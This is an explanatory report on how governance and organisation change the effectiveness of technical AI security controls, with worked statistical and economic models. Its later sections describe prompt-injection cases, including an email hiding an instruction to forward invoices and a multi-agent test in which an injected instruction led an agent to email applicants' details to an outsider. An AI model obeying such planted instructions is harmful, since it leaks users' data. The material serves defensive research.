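# How organisation and governance change the effectiveness of technical AI security controls

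## Technical controls, organisational factors and what moderation means

Technical security controls for artificial intelligence (AI) are mechanisms in software, hardware or the model itself that prevent, detect or limit attacks or misuse. Researchers and vendors mostly test these controls in isolation, against a prepared set of attacks. Companies then run them with whatever staff, money and rules they have, and experts disagree about how much a control's effectiveness depends on the company. Much of the evidence comes from general cybersecurity, where people have counted breaches and insurance claims for longer than they have counted attacks on AI systems.

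A hypothetical company has ten AI applications and buys a filter against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in the text a language model reads so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. The attacker may type the instructions into a chat window, or hide them in a web page or email that the model will process later. The filter stops 90% of attempts in the vendor's tests. The company installs it on four applications, including the public chatbot, but not on the other six, which include an assistant that reads suppliers' emails and can look up invoices. The filter therefore can't stop an attack emailed to that assistant.

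The filter's efficacy, 90 in 100, is how well it works under test conditions, when correctly installed and used. Its effectiveness is how much it reduces incidents or harm in the organisation that uses it. Here it stops 36 attempts in 100 if attackers spread their attempts evenly over the ten applications, and fewer if they target the unprotected ones.

The distinction between efficacy and effectiveness comes from health research. Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Tempering implementation optimism*, put it as two questions, "can it work?" and "does it work in practice?", and attribute the gap between the answers to limited time, uneven training and competing priorities among the people who deliver a treatment. *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* points out that efficacy is necessary but not sufficient for effectiveness. A disappointing result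 in the field is therefore ambiguous unless someone has already tested efficacy. Likewise, if an injection attack succeeds at the company, the managers cannot tell from the incident count alone whether they bought a poor filter or put a good one in too few places.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a prompt on a phone, is a real example of such a gap in general cybersecurity. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a meta-review of 18 studies, reports two findings about it. Meyer and colleagues studied individual Microsoft accounts and found that MFA cut the risk of compromise by 99 per cent. The insurance broker Marsh compared whole organisations and found that, of the eleven controls it tested, MFA was associated with the smallest drop in claims. Uneven roll-out could explain MFA's low ranking, since one account without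 it can be enough to let an attacker in. Another possible explanation is that Marsh's clients are large firms whose attackers know how to get round a phone prompt. Marsh also tested each control separately, without adjusting for anything else the organisations did, so the ranking may be partly a statistical artefact.

### The main technical controls

"Control" often has a wider meaning than it does here. One definition in *security control and privacy control*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also includes policies, procedures and organisational structures. Separating technical controls from these makes it possible to ask how one affects the other.

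Access control limits which people and programs may query a model, copy or change its weights (the numbers it has learned) or access its training data. Input filters screen what goes into a model for content such as injected instructions, and output filters screen what comes out for content such as personal data. Adversarial training adds attack examples, with their correct answers, to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. According to NIST (2025), this usually reduces accuracy on ordinary data somewhat and requires a good deal of computing. Logging records what users, programs and models do, and monitoring searches those records for signs of an attack and alerts staff. Isolation runs a model or its tools in a closed-off environment, so that an attacker who takes over one part of the system cannot easily reach the rest. Least privilege gives each user, program and AI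 agent only the access its task requires.

Prompt injection targets a model in use. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. NIST describes an early example in which attackers sent spam full of words typical of legitimate mail. A spam filter trained on those messages began to block legitimate mail too, which made it useless. Data scientists usually choose and clean the training data, while security staff usually monitor the running systems, so a company needs both groups to protect against both attacks.

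All of these controls except adversarial training appear in a draft outline that NIST (2026) released for comment, which covers systems that classify or forecast. The draft assumes that the organisation already has a risk management process, a cybersecurity programme and a standard baseline of other controls. In a company that lacks them, the listed controls do not have the support that the draft assumes.

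### Four organisational factors

*Team alignment* is how far data science and security staff share goals, information, responsibilities and procedures. An outsider can assess it by checking for joint reviews of AI systems before launch and a named owner for each control. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a machine learning developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations (in some, one person did both jobs). They concluded that machine learning environments were "illegible" to security analysts, who could not see what happened inside them. In the invented company, low alignment would mean that the security team bought the filter without knowing that the data scientists had built an email assistant.

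*Governance maturity* is how far an organisation has defined decision rights, policies, ownership, checks and follow-up, and how far it carries them out. Whether it carries them out is harder to observe. A written rule that no application goes live without the filter may be symbolic adoption, which means a practice taken up for appearance. A record of a launch that someone stopped under that rule is better evidence that the organisation follows it.

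Researchers also define governance in ways that make it hard to study its effect on technical controls. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, uses the word for access controls, data segmentation and other limits on what a deployed AI system can reach and do. That suits Choi's economic model, but it makes governance consist partly of technical controls, so it is hard to treat governance as something that changes their effect. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026), a maturity model for AI tools that employees bring to work themselves, has a similar problem because one of its scores is defined so that it rises whenever an organisation adds controls. To test whether governance makes controls work better, researchers need a measure of governance that excludes the controls.

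*Resources* are the staff and money that an organisation devotes to securing its AI systems, and the obvious measures are headcount and budget. Stated concern is a poor substitute for these measures, since all 28 organisations told Siva Kumar and colleagues that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign people to it. An organisation can also have resources without governance. For example, a company may spend heavily on security tools while nobody has the authority to make a product team use them.

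*Framework quality* concerns the security framework, the published set of risks, controls or procedures that an organisation uses to plan and check its security. Two features of a framework are open to inspection. One is how many of the known attacks it addresses: NIST ties each sample control in its draft to numbered attacks in its own taxonomy, so a reader can look for attacks that have no control against them. The other is testability. NIST's *security control assessment*|

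 in the glossary's sense checks whether a control is correctly in place, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome, and some wording makes this far easier than other wording. The draft's advice to scan for vulnerabilities at deployment and after every significant model change leaves dates that an assessor can check. Its advice to "consider" separate identities for training pipelines leaves almost nothing to check, because any organisation can reply that it considered them.

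### Moderation

A moderator changes the size or direction of another factor's effect. Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*, set out the standard way to test for one, which is to add a product term to a regression. For a technical control C and an organisational factor O, the equation is:

incident rate = b₀ + b₁C + b₂O + b₃(C × O)

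Let C be 1 if an organisation has the control and 0 if it doesn't, and let O be 1 if its governance is strong and 0 if it is weak. The control changes the incident rate by b₁ under weak governance and by b₁ + b₃ under strong governance. If b₃ is zero, the control has the same effect under both. The figures below are invented.

| Incidents per 100 organisations | Without the control | With the control | Reduction |
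|---|---|---|---|
| Weak governance | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Strong governance | 15 | 5 | 10 |

b₀ is 20, b₁ is −4 and b₂ is −5. If the two effects simply added up, organisations with both the control and strong governance would have 20 − 4 − 5 = 11 incidents. They have 5, which is 6 fewer, so the interaction, b₃, is −6. Its size is the difference between the two reductions, 10 and 4. The formula in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the same answer: 5 − 16 − 15 + 20 = −6.

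Moderation can also be negative, with stronger governance reducing the benefit of a technical control. In Choi's model, security spending lowers the probability of a breach, governance maturity limits the damage a breach can do, and the expected loss is the probability multiplied by the damage. Suppose that monitoring halves the probability. If the expected loss is 20 under weak governance and 10 under strong governance, monitoring reduces it by 10 in the first case and by 5 in the second. The absolute reduction is smaller in the better-governed organisation because it has less left to lose, although the percentage reduction is 50% in both.

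This is an instance of a general rule. As Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, explain, the presence and extent of moderation depend on whether one measures effects as differences or as ratios, and if both factors cause the outcome, moderation will appear on at least one of the two scales. It therefore means little to learn that some organisational factor moderates some control. A useful finding gives the direction, the size and the scale. (In the invented table the direction is the same on both: the control removes a fifth of incidents under weak governance and two thirds under strong.)

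Interactions are also hard to detect. Suppose a researcher finds 100 organisations for each of the four cells in the table and records whether each had an incident. The standard error of the interaction would be about 7 points, more than the 6 points the researcher hopes to find. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researcher would need about 1,000 organisations per cell. Measurement error makes detection harder still, as Baron and Kenny warn, and governance is difficult to measure because network scans miss it and questionnaires rely on self-reports. A study of a few hundred firms that finds no moderation is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

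### Direct causes, mediators and confounders

An organisational factor can affect the number of incidents without moderating the effect of a technical control. In the table, strong governance is associated with 15 incidents instead of 20 even without the control. If governance causes that difference, it has a direct effect on incidents. For example, a manager who refuses to connect an AI assistant to the payment system prevents some incidents whether or not the company has a filter.

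A mediator lies on the path between a cause and its outcome. Suppose the invented company raises its security budget and uses the money to install the filter on the remaining six applications, and incidents fall. Coverage, the share of the company's AI systems that run the control, then mediates the effect of the budget on incidents. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) presents a conceptual model of AI tools for security analysts in which governance controls moderate the link between AI capability and its value to managers, while the fit with analysts' daily work mediates it.

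A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, which creates a misleading association between them. Banks, for example, attract many attackers, so they both spend more on security and suffer more attacks. Woods and Böhme show in *SoK* that simple statistics can link higher security spending to more compromise in this way, and that security helps once the analysis accounts for threat and exposure. Governance maturity can itself be a confounder. In one dataset that *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* covers, 69 per cent of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without. MFA has no obvious way of helping a firm restore its files, so mature organisations probably both adopt MFA and recover better.

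Coverage makes the roles harder to distinguish than their definitions suggest. Suppose the only effect of strong governance is that the filter runs on all ten applications. A researcher who records whether each company owns the filter will find that governance moderates its effect. A researcher who instead records the share of applications it runs on may find no moderation, because coverage is now part of C. Igelström and colleagues list a well-defined exposure as a condition of causal inference, meaning that it can't have several versions with different effects, and "owns the filter" fails that condition badly. Part of the dispute about AI security controls is therefore about what counts as the control and what counts as the organisation.

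Some argue that a control's effectiveness depends on the organisation that runs it, so that b₃ is large and the control has no single effect across organisations. Others argue that effectiveness depends mostly on technical design, so that b₁ is large and a well-designed control protects a careless organisation nearly as well as a careful one. Sceptics reply that governance measures mostly record paperwork and confidence, so that O, as researchers usually measure it, is weak evidence of what an organisation does.

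## The case that control and organisation work as one system

A vendor can measure a filter's efficacy in a laboratory, but on the joint view the filter has no effectiveness of its own, because protection depends on both the filter and how the company works, and changing either one alters how much the other contributes. The idea predates computer security. Researchers developed it in British coal mines around 1950, and engineers who study industrial accidents later argued for something similar.

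### The same machines, two ways of working

As British coal mines mechanised, output rose less than expected. Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London offered an explanation in a 1951 article on "longwall" mining, in which machines cut coal along one long face. According to the summary in Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a small team had previously done the whole job by hand. Longwall mining divided the job among three shifts and spread the men over long distances, so nobody saw all of it. Morale fell and the men blamed one another. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that Bamforth, a former miner, had also found a mechanised seam where self-managing teams did well. The 1951 article left that seam out because the regional coal board objected to any mention of it.

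Better evidence came from Durham a few years later. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, and each group was paid for its own task. On the other, 41 men formed a single team, shared their pay equally and rotated between tasks.

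| | Fourteen groups | One team |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Production cycles running late | 69% | 5% |
| Working time spent outside the main tasks | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts missed because of accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |

The men who shovelled coal on the conventional face also set the roof supports, and they cared little whether the way they set them slowed the next shift. The next shift did not object because it was paid extra for the added work. Workers on that face spent about a quarter of their total time on tasks that one group had created for another.

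Trist and colleagues warn that they compared only one pair of coal faces, and think the result establishes the direction of the difference but perhaps not its size. Pay could also explain the difference, since only the single team had a financial interest in the whole cycle. A second comparison in the same work partly addresses this, using two neighbouring teams with identical equipment and pay terms. One team rotated its members freely, while the other let them settle into fixed jobs. The rotating team extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. When the workload rose sharply, one-day absences doubled in the team with fixed jobs and hardly changed in the other. So organisation still made a difference with pay held constant, though a far smaller one than the 17 points in the table.

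Both comparisons hold the equipment constant and vary the organisation, so they show that organisation affected output with that equipment. They do not show moderation, which would mean that organisation changed the value of the equipment. To test for that, the researchers would also have needed results for older tools under both arrangements, to fill all four cells of the interaction table.

Trist and his colleague Fred Emery drew a stronger conclusion, which they called joint optimisation: a company that perfects only its technology or only its social arrangements will get less from the two together than it could. They also found that good arrangements were hard to keep. Trist reports that at a textile company in Ahmedabad, teams of weavers took over groups of looms with excellent results, and the company extended the method to its non-automatic loomsheds. Those sheds returned to the old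 ways after training lapsed and new middle managers arrived who knew little of what had happened. An organisation can lose the arrangement that made its technology productive even when the technology hasn't changed, so an assessment of the organisation's strength may be out of date within a few years.

### Safety as a property of the whole plant

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) makes the corresponding argument about accidents. Engineers can test a valve's reliability, which is the probability that it will meet its specification over time under given conditions. Safety can't be tested that way because it is an emergent property, arising from the interaction of the parts. Leveson calls statements about a valve's safety "meaningless" without information about the plant around it. Efficacy corresponds to the valve's reliability, and effectiveness to the plant's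 safety.

One of Leveson's examples is a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low, as programmed. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component had met its specification, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

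A protective device can even contribute to the loss. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. An automatic system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, the plant's waste-gas burner. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. The designers and operators had believed that the catalyst could not react with the chemical they used to warm it. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The surrounding conditions moderated the device's effect, changing its direction as well as its size.

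Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats such losses as failures of control. A controller, which may be a program, an operator or a manager, acts on information about the state of the system and uses feedback to correct it. Losses occur when the information is wrong, the feedback is missing or the controller lacks the authority to act. Leveson holds that the same analysis works for security because it looks for ways a loss could happen, whether or not anyone intends it. In the invented company with ten AI applications, the security manager may believe that the filter covers everything because no report has mentioned the email assistant. The filter works, but the company lacks the feedback that would show the manager where to put it.

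AI systems make such beliefs go out of date quickly. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) distinguishes what an AI system can do from what its governance covers, and argues that the danger lies in the capabilities left uncovered. In its example, an agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web may let data out by a route that no rule covers. A company can write rules for ordinary software against a known list of capabilities, but an AI system's capabilities keep changing, so coverage can fall even when nobody has removed a control. Adding rules does not necessarily help, because some may cover things the system cannot do. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that formal governance can even grow while a company's real ability to intervene shrinks, especially when the company depends on opaque AI systems from outside suppliers. If this hypothesis is right, the "organisation"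 in the joint view has to mean the people who can see a system and stop it.

Defences also decay. Managers at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had saved money by cutting staff, postponing maintenance and switching off the refrigeration before a leak there in 1984 caused the worst industrial accident in history. Leveson argues that no single decision caused the disaster, and that if the actual trigger had not set it off, something else soon would have.

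These cases show how organisation and technology can interact, but they are a poor guide to how much the two usually interact. Investigators report on plants that exploded and rarely on plants with equally careless managers that did not, so nobody can calculate from these cases how much the carelessness raised the risk. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific studies have compared methods based on STAMP with older ones. "Meaningless" is also too strong a word for statements about a single component. A valve that jams half the time is a bad valve in nearly any plant, and an emergent property can still depend mostly on one part.

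Some recent work on AI argues less carefully that controls and organisation work as one system. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* divides safeguards into technical, governance and human "pillars" and calls them interdependent because each addresses risks that the others miss. For example, technical controls can stop data from leaving the company but can't stop a chatbot from inventing facts. That is a good reason to have all three, but it doesn't show that they depend on each other. If each pillar deals with separate risks, their effects simply add up, and a technical control prevents the same number of incidents whether or not the company has the other two.

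*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* describes a technical control that depends on the organisation using it. An AI tool drafts database queries for security analysts, and a separate program called a broker runs only those that fit approved templates and stay within limits on time and data. Sensitive queries wait for a person's approval. Unless somebody owns the templates and somebody reviews the requests, the broker will block useful work or let through what it shouldn't. The paper claims only that the design is plausible and ready for controlled evaluation, and it does not measure how much the broker's value varies between companies.

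### A chain of conditions

A filter stops an attack only if it is running on the system under attack, the staff have set it up properly and it recognises the attack. If those conditions are independent, their probabilities multiply:

share of attacks stopped = efficacy × coverage × correct configuration

The configuration score is the share of installed filters that staff have set up and maintained as the vendor intended. For simplicity, we assume that a badly configured filter stops nothing. In the example below, which uses invented figures, the weak organisation has a coverage of 0.60 and a configuration score of 0.80, and the strong one has 0.95 for both.

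| | Weak organisation | Strong organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped, efficacy 0.90 | 43.2% | 81.2% |
| Attacks stopped, efficacy 0.99 | 47.5% | 89.3% |
| Gain from the better filter | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |

The better filter helps the strong organisation nearly twice as much as the weak one. Even a perfect filter would stop only 48% of attacks in the weak organisation, and the strong organisation could beat that with a filter that stops 54% in tests. If the weak organisation kept its old filter and raised coverage to 0.95, it would gain 25 percentage points, about six times as much as from the upgrade. This is the most persuasive argument for the joint view, because it assumes only that a control does nothing on a system where nobody has installed it, and needs no theory of emergence.

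Incomplete coverage is plausible. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which only 22% of organisations applied their access-control frameworks consistently. The survey does not show what share of systems lacked a control, so it cannot provide a number for the model.

However, the value of good organisation also depends on how well the filter works. If the filter stopped only 30% of attacks in tests, the strong organisation would stop 27% and the weak one 14%, a difference of 13 percentage points instead of 38. If the filter stopped none, organisation would make no difference. The chain model therefore gives no general reason to put organisation ahead of technical design. Which one a company should improve first depends on which is further from 1.

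The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. The better filter increases the number of attacks stopped by exactly 10% in both organisations. On a logarithmic scale, the product becomes a sum, log(efficacy) + log(coverage) + log(configuration), and the interaction disappears. A researcher who works with ratios could therefore correctly report from this table that the organisation does not moderate the filter's effect.

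That researcher would reach a different answer by counting the attacks that get through, which are the ones that hurt the company. The better filter cuts them from 56.8% to 52.5% in the weak organisation, a fall of 8%. In the strong one it cuts them from 18.8% to 10.7%, a fall of 43%. The interaction is now large when measured as a ratio too. Anyone claiming moderation therefore has to state the outcome as well as the scale. A company deciding what to buy will usually find the difference in incidents or losses more useful than the ratio, because it can compare that difference with the price.

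### What the multiplication leaves out

The three terms may not be independent. Suppose the invented company's filter stops 90% of attacks on the four applications where it runs, but would stop only 50% on the other six, where injected instructions arrive inside long documents. Installing it everywhere would raise the share of attacks stopped from 36% to 66%, whereas the chain model, which assumes an efficacy of 0.90 throughout, would predict 90%. Vendors and customers probably start with the applications where a filter works best, so the model is likely to exaggerate the benefit of extending the filter to the rest.

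A better filter can also reduce its own coverage. The 0.99 filter may block more legitimate messages, and irritated product teams may switch it off. If that cut coverage in the weak organisation from 0.60 to 0.50, the company would stop 39.6% of attacks, fewer than with the worse filter. Leveson criticises event-chain models for leaving out this kind of feedback. Leveson also objects that analysts choose the links in a chain subjectively, and the objection applies here. A monitoring tool, for instance, needs a further link because someone has to read its alerts in time. An analyst can make the organisation look as important as they like by adding more organisational links, each a little below 1.

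The most serious difficulty is that the model assumes attackers spread their attempts evenly over a company's systems, whereas competent attackers look for systems without the filter. If half of the attackers went straight to such a system, the strong organisation would stop 41% of attacks and the weak one 22%, half as many as before. If all of them did, neither organisation would stop any, even if the strong one had left only a single forgotten chatbot unfiltered. Raising coverage from 60% to 95% would then achieve nothing, but raising it to 100% would let the strong organisation's filter stop 86% of attacks. Organisation would therefore matter a great deal, but only once it was nearly perfect, and a study that compared average companies with slightly better ones could easily miss the effect.

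Persistent attackers strengthen the interaction instead. Suppose an attacker makes ten independent attempts on randomly chosen systems and needs one success. The strong organisation has a 13% chance of stopping all ten with the 0.90 filter and a 32% chance with the 0.99 filter. The weak organisation's chance is below 0.1% with either. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from each failure, so these figures probably overstate both organisations' chances.

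### When governance and security spending replace each other

In the chain model, organisation and technical design are complements, meaning that an improvement in one makes an improvement in the other more valuable. They can also be substitutes, so that an improvement in one makes the other less valuable. Choi has an economic model in which both things happen. A firm chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d) in order to maximise its profit:

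π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

θ is the capability of the AI, and μ is the firm's readiness to make productive use of it. Together they determine how much each unit of deployment earns. The term α²/2 is the cost of reorganising work, which grows faster than deployment does. The fraction α/(α + d) is the probability of a breach through the firm's AI systems. It is one half if the firm spends as much on security as it deploys. λαθ is the damage if a breach occurs, and λ, the size of breach losses, is where governance enters. Firms with better containment, such as tighter limits on what each system can reach, have a lower λ.

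Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems more data and authority when their governance has not caught up, so damage rises with capability. Choi treats λ as fixed in the short run because firms build up data segmentation and access limits over years and find rapid changes expensive. A sensible firm may therefore knowingly accept weak governance for a while.

The firm should spend on security until the last unit prevents exactly one unit of expected loss. That condition is λθα²/(α + d)² = 1, which gives d = α(√(λθ) − 1). Spending is positive only if λθ is greater than 1. The breach probability is then 1/√(λθ), so the expected loss is α√(λθ). Adding the security spending gives a total security cost of 2α√(λθ) − α, and profit becomes:

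π = (θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2

This is largest where the bracket equals α, so the best level of deployment is:

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

The result agrees with Choi's Proposition 1 and reproduces the paper's numerical examples. For instance, when θ and μ are both 2, it gives a deployment of 1.00 for healthcare (λ = 2) and 1.84 for financial services (λ = 1.25). Choi calculated these λ values by dividing each industry's average breach cost in IBM's 2024 figures by the global average.

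Better AI can lead a firm to use less of it. Set μ to 4 and double capability from 1 to 2:

| | Deployment at θ = 1 | Deployment at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large breach losses (λ = 4) | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| Small breach losses (λ = 1) | 4.00 | 4.17 |

The formula still holds when λ and θ are both 1, where security spending is zero. For any λ above 1, deployment falls as capability rises until θ equals λ, after which deployment rises. A firm with weak governance limits deployment because a more capable system would have more access than the firm can contain.

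When deployment is fixed, governance and security spending are substitutes. The last unit of security spending prevents an expected loss of λθα²/(α + d)², which is proportional to λ. If α, d and θ are all 2, that loss is 2 for a badly governed firm with λ = 4 and 0.5 for a well-governed firm with λ = 1. Since the unit costs 1, the badly governed firm should spend more and the well-governed firm has already spent too much.

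The pattern changes when firms can adjust their deployment. In Choi's industry examples, the best level of security spending is 0.50 for retail (λ = 0.71), 1.00 for industrial firms, 1.07 for financial services (λ = 1.25) and 1.00 for healthcare (λ = 2). Reducing λ from 2 to 1.25 raises spending slightly, because the firm deploys much more AI and has more to protect. Reducing it further, to 0.71, cuts spending by about half. Governance and spending therefore rise together over the first range, while governance replaces spending over the second.

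The model also implies that breach counts can be a misleading measure of governance. In the example with μ at 4 and θ at 2, the firm with small breach losses deploys three times as much AI as the other, spends less on security and has a breach probability of 71% instead of 35%. Its expected breach losses are also higher, at 5.9 against 3.8, but it is far more profitable because it gets much more use out of AI. A researcher who had only breach records, as those who study hospital breaches more or less do, would conclude that the firm's governance had failed.

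None of this is evidence that governance has these effects in real firms, because Choi's model assumes that better governance reduces breach losses and works out what would follow. The model also assumes that firms give more capable AI wider access, and without that assumption better AI no longer leads firms to deploy less. Choi notes that no existing dataset records how much authority firms give AI systems of different capability. As a test, the paper proposes checking whether advances in AI reduce deployment in industries with high breach losses and increase it elsewhere. As the first section noted, Choi's "governance" also includes access controls and segmentation, so part of what looks like governance replacing security spending is one technical control replacing another.

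An organisational improvement can complement a filter or substitute for it, depending on what it changes. If the invented company keeps an up-to-date list of its AI applications, its security team will install the filter in more places, and a better filter becomes more valuable. Removing the email assistant's access to invoices reduces the damage a successful injection can do, which makes a better filter on that assistant less valuable. A well-run company will probably make both changes.

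The two effects can cancel out. Suppose that a successful attack costs the weak organisation in the chain model $10,000 and the strong one $5,000 because it contains attacks better. Per 100 attempts, upgrading the filter from 0.90 to 0.99 saves the weak organisation about $43,000 and the strong one about $41,000. A study of financial losses would find almost no interaction between the filter and the organisation. Yet before the upgrade, the weak organisation was losing $568,000 per 100 attempts and the strong one $94,000, mostly because they ran the same filter differently.

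## The case for putting technical design first

In the chain model, a good filter achieves little in a weak organisation because staff install it in too few places or set it up badly. People who put technical design first think it does more good to design controls that depend less on the organisation than to improve the organisation itself.

For example, a company that uses passwords and phone prompts for login depends on every employee to notice a fake login page. With phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey or a hardware key, the employee's device checks the site's address. Even if the employee is fooled, the device gives the fake site nothing that would work on the real one.

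With secure defaults, the supplier ships the product with risky features switched off, which protects customers who never change the settings. Automatic updates install security fixes without waiting for an administrator, and product teams cannot switch off enforced isolation.

An AI agent is harder to protect in this way because a language model reads its instructions and data as one stream of text.

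### How CaMeL limits an agent

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025 so that an agent's security would not depend on a model recognising an attack. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL combines two ideas. One, from Simon Willison, is to keep the planning model away from text that an outsider may have written. The other, from older security research, is to label each piece of data with its source and who may read it.

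Suppose an employee of the invented company asks the email assistant to send Anna in accounts the total from a supplier's latest invoice. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the supplier's email to forward every invoice to an outside address. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A "privileged" language model reads the employee's request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the total and sends it to Anna.
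2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A "quarantined" language model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the total. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The interpreter labels the answer with its source and its permitted readers.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's security policies. One policy might be that invoice data may go only to staff.

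The hidden instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't send email, and the program has no step that forwards invoices. The attacker can still corrupt the data, for instance by getting the model to report a false total. If the program's actions depend on what the email contains, the attacker can also influence which action it takes.

CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in the available tests, but the results differ, mainly in how much useful work it prevents. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the original result as 67% of tasks completed on AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks and attacks. Designers of rival systems report worse figures. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system. *AgentSys* (2026) also found no successful attacks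 and a loss of more than half the ordinary tasks, in tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on teams of agents with five models. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL. On average, CaMeL cut the share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The drop was probably smaller for those models because the privileged model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen, and stronger models do this better.

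CaMeL's benefit depended heavily on the model. Without it, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL could not lower the success rate for the newer model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's resistance may not extend to attacks outside this test.

The researchers also ran CaMeL without any security policies, because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. The fall from 12.9% to 0.2% therefore came from separating planning from reading, which a company would get by installing CaMeL. The researchers did have to document what each tool returns, but that is a one-off job. This is good evidence for putting design first, because the test left out most of what an organisation would contribute.

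CaMeL still depends on the organisation to write good security policies. Without them, it prevents an attacker from adding actions, but it doesn't check whether the planned actions send data to the wrong people. Tallam and Miller point out that each tool needs its own policy, so a company with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. If employees receive too many approval requests, they will approve them without reading them. Tallam and Miller work at a security start-up and present no data from companies that run CaMeL, but both problems are plausible. CaMeL also treats the employee's own request as trusted, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who persuades an employee to paste in a harmful one.

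A company can also lose the guarantee by connecting agents to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked them to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. An instruction hidden in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

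The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions, every such hierarchy of agents has this weakness if any of its tools returns untrusted data. In their larger test, 0.5% of attacks on GPT-4.1 and 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded because of it. When they changed the design so that agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, no attacks succeeded, but the completion rate fell by a further 3.2 points on average. An architect could therefore void the original guarantee by connecting agents carelessly, but the new design makes that particular care unnecessary.

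### Governance cannot repair a control that does not work

Good management also can't make an ineffective control effective. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that defences that rely on prompt wording or on training the model remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, 52% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded with no defence and 40% succeeded with one prompt-based defence. A company could install that defence on every application, audit it every month and still stop fewer than a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Designs that constrain the agent from outside the model, including CaMeL, kept the success rate below 3%, though the agents completed fewer ordinary tasks.

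Good governance may make a weak control more dangerous. A committee that sees the filter running on all ten of the invented company's applications may feel safe giving the email assistant access to payments.

A well-governed company would test such a filter on its own systems, notice the failures, and then replace it or remove the assistant's access to invoices. Governance helps here by changing the technology, but it doesn't make the old filter work any better. This benefit can still look like moderation in a study that records only whether each company has "a prompt-injection defence", because well-run companies may choose better ones.

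### What the Anthropic and Theorem proofs guarantee

A bug in CaMeL's interpreter could undo the protection. Tallam and Miller therefore suggest a formal proof that the interpreter keeps secret data out of public outputs except through approved channels. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the start-up Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse).

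The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 of them, that the compiled test program will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without crashing, misusing memory or failing a check that its programmers wrote into the code. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. A separate program, the proof checker Rocq, verified each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The work took a few weeks, and Claude patched bugs it found along the way.

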